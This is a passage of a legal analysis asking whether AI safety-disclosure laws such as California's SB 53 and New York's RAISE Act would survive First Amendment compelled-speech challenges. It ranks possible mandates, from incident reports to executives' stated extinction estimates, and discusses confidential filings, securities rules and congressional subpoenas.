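Nobody appears to have brought a free-speech challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by then. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger both, although it quotes a lawyer on California's side who expects the state to win. In April 2026 xAI also challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, partly over its disclosure requirements, and the Justice Department joined the case on other grounds, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). President Trump's December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information.

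### Protected opinion or ordinary safety regulation?

Business groups argue that a judgment about risk is an opinion and that the state can't order anyone to express one. In the climate case, the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that California could run its own campaign about global warming but couldn't make companies repeat its views. The Chamber of Commerce added that if anything useful to an audience counted as commercial speech, states could demand to know executives' political affiliations. Both arguments appear in Legal Newsline's *California’s ‘ventriloquist’ act has business world on its knee*.

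Their concern is reasonable for AI. An official who thought AI companies were reckless could design a report that made them sound reckless while asking only for the company's "assessment." An official who thought the danger was a hoax could use the same kind of request to make them play it down.

Defenders of disclosure laws reply that safety regulation has always required companies to make judgments. A drug maker must say which patients shouldn't take its drug, and a treadmill maker must decide whether its evidence suggests a danger. At the climate hearing in January, California argued that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing a policy, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). Courts have accepted some compulsory explanations. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit rejected a free-speech challenge to an SEC rule that required companies to explain why they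 bought back their own shares, though it found other faults with the rule.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports relaxed judicial review of laws that give people accurate information about products. It argues in its brief that without such laws, AI companies control what the public learns about their systems, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Another brief compares AB 2013 to ingredient labels, according to 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know*.

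The defenders have the better argument about dangers in a company's own product. Reporting that a model helped testers with a pathogen expresses no view on AI policy, and the Court in *NIFLA* did not question accepted safety warnings. But the business groups are more persuasive about humanity's overall prospects, because any estimate depends partly on how governments and rival companies are expected to behave. Strict review could also backfire on companies, since legislators who can't require disclosure may regulate the technology directly, as the Ninth Circuit suggested California could do with emissions.

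### Which AI mandates would survive?

Here are five possible requirements, from the easiest to defend in court to the hardest:

| Requirement | Rulings that help the state | Rulings that help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Oregon drug prices; a company's own emissions | Few |
| Publish test results | *CTIA*; Fifth Circuit on cigarette warnings | Conflict minerals; glyphosate |
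| Publish the company's risk framework | *X Corp.*, on existing policies | *X Corp.*, on the state's categories; *NetChoice* |
| Publish a company estimate of the risk | Share buybacks | Climate-risk reports; *NetChoice* |
| State the chief executive's personal credence | None directly | Flag salute; *NIFLA* |

An incident report describes a past event in the company's own operations, but deciding whether an event must be reported can require an opinion. For example, a company could object that SB 53 makes it predict catastrophic risk when it decides whether a model's deception is reportable. A rule that required companies to report any unauthorized entry into an outside computer would avoid this problem.

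Requiring a company to publish how often testers got its model to help with a pathogen is much like requiring it to publish its emissions. The company would have a stronger objection if it also had to draw a disputed conclusion from the results. Test results are harder to treat as commercial speech when the company uses the model only internally, because no customer is deciding whether to buy it. The state would then have to argue that investors need the results.

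A requirement to publish a safety framework is fairly safe from a compelled-speech challenge if the company only has to publish a policy it already has. California's SB 53 goes further by specifying what the framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that rejected the idea of catastrophic AI risk could argue that the state was making it discuss a contested subject on the state's terms. California could answer that the law concerns dangers from the company's own models and doesn't require anyone to give opinions about lawful speech.

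A compulsory estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much like the climate-risk reports, because it predicts uncertain events on a subject that divides politicians. EPA's worst-case scenarios for chemical plants were closer to routine calculations, but AI risk has no accepted formula. A state could instead require the test results and pay its own experts to make the estimate. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to connect disclosures to a company's products.

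A law that made Altman or Amodei publish a personal probability of extinction would be the most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. Each is an individual, and his view of humanity's future isn't one of the terms on which his company sells its products. A supporter could argue that an executive's belief is a fact about the executive, just as a company's reason for buying back shares is a fact about the company, but the same reasoning would let a state make people announce their religion. A court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny and ask why disclosing the company's risk evidence wouldn't be enough.

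The state could more easily defend requiring an executive to sign a statement that the company's report doesn't understate the risk than requiring the executive to publish a number. The signed statement would resemble the certification of financial reports and would concern one product. But it would still make the executive vouch for a belief, so requiring it is legally riskier for the state than requiring test results.

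### Telling an agency, investors or a committee

Nobody can mistake a confidential report for a company's public message, and an agency could hardly inspect companies that were free to ignore its questions. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment firm's objection to giving the SEC a confidential list of its holdings, partly because only the agency would see it.

The Ninth Circuit gives confidentiality less weight. The reports in *NetChoice* were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied because the state was forcing companies to write them. SB 53's requirement to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal models is therefore more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than it looks. New York may find it easier to defend the RAISE Act, because the Second Circuit has traditionally read *Zauderer* broadly.

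Courts have more reason to be lenient when reviewing disclosure rules for securities filings, because the filings are part of an offer to sell something. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the communications that government can regulate without violating the First Amendment. Yet the risk factors in a prospectus involve the same kind of prediction that the Ninth Circuit objected to in SB 261. The best way to reconcile the court's objection with securities law is that SB 261 applied whether or not a company was selling securities, and singled out one politically contested subject. A rule that made AI companies tell investors the probability of extinction could also be challenged for singling out a contested subject, even if it applied only to companies selling shares.

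Witnesses under subpoena generally have to answer relevant questions, even about their beliefs. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a retired army officer who was suing CBS for libel question the producer of a television program about what he had believed while making it. Congress can also compel testimony, within limits. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned the conviction of a labor organizer who had refused to tell a House subcommittee which of his former associates had been Communists, because the subcommittee hadn't made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a college instructor who wouldn't say whether he was a Communist.

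A Senate committee drafting an AI safety bill could probably subpoena a chief executive and require him to state how likely he thinks AI is to cause human extinction, but courts would probably strike down a statute ordering him to publish the same estimate. The committee would need to explain why the answer mattered to the bill, and he could explain the answer however he liked. He could still refuse under the Fifth Amendment if a truthful answer might help prosecutors convict him of a crime.
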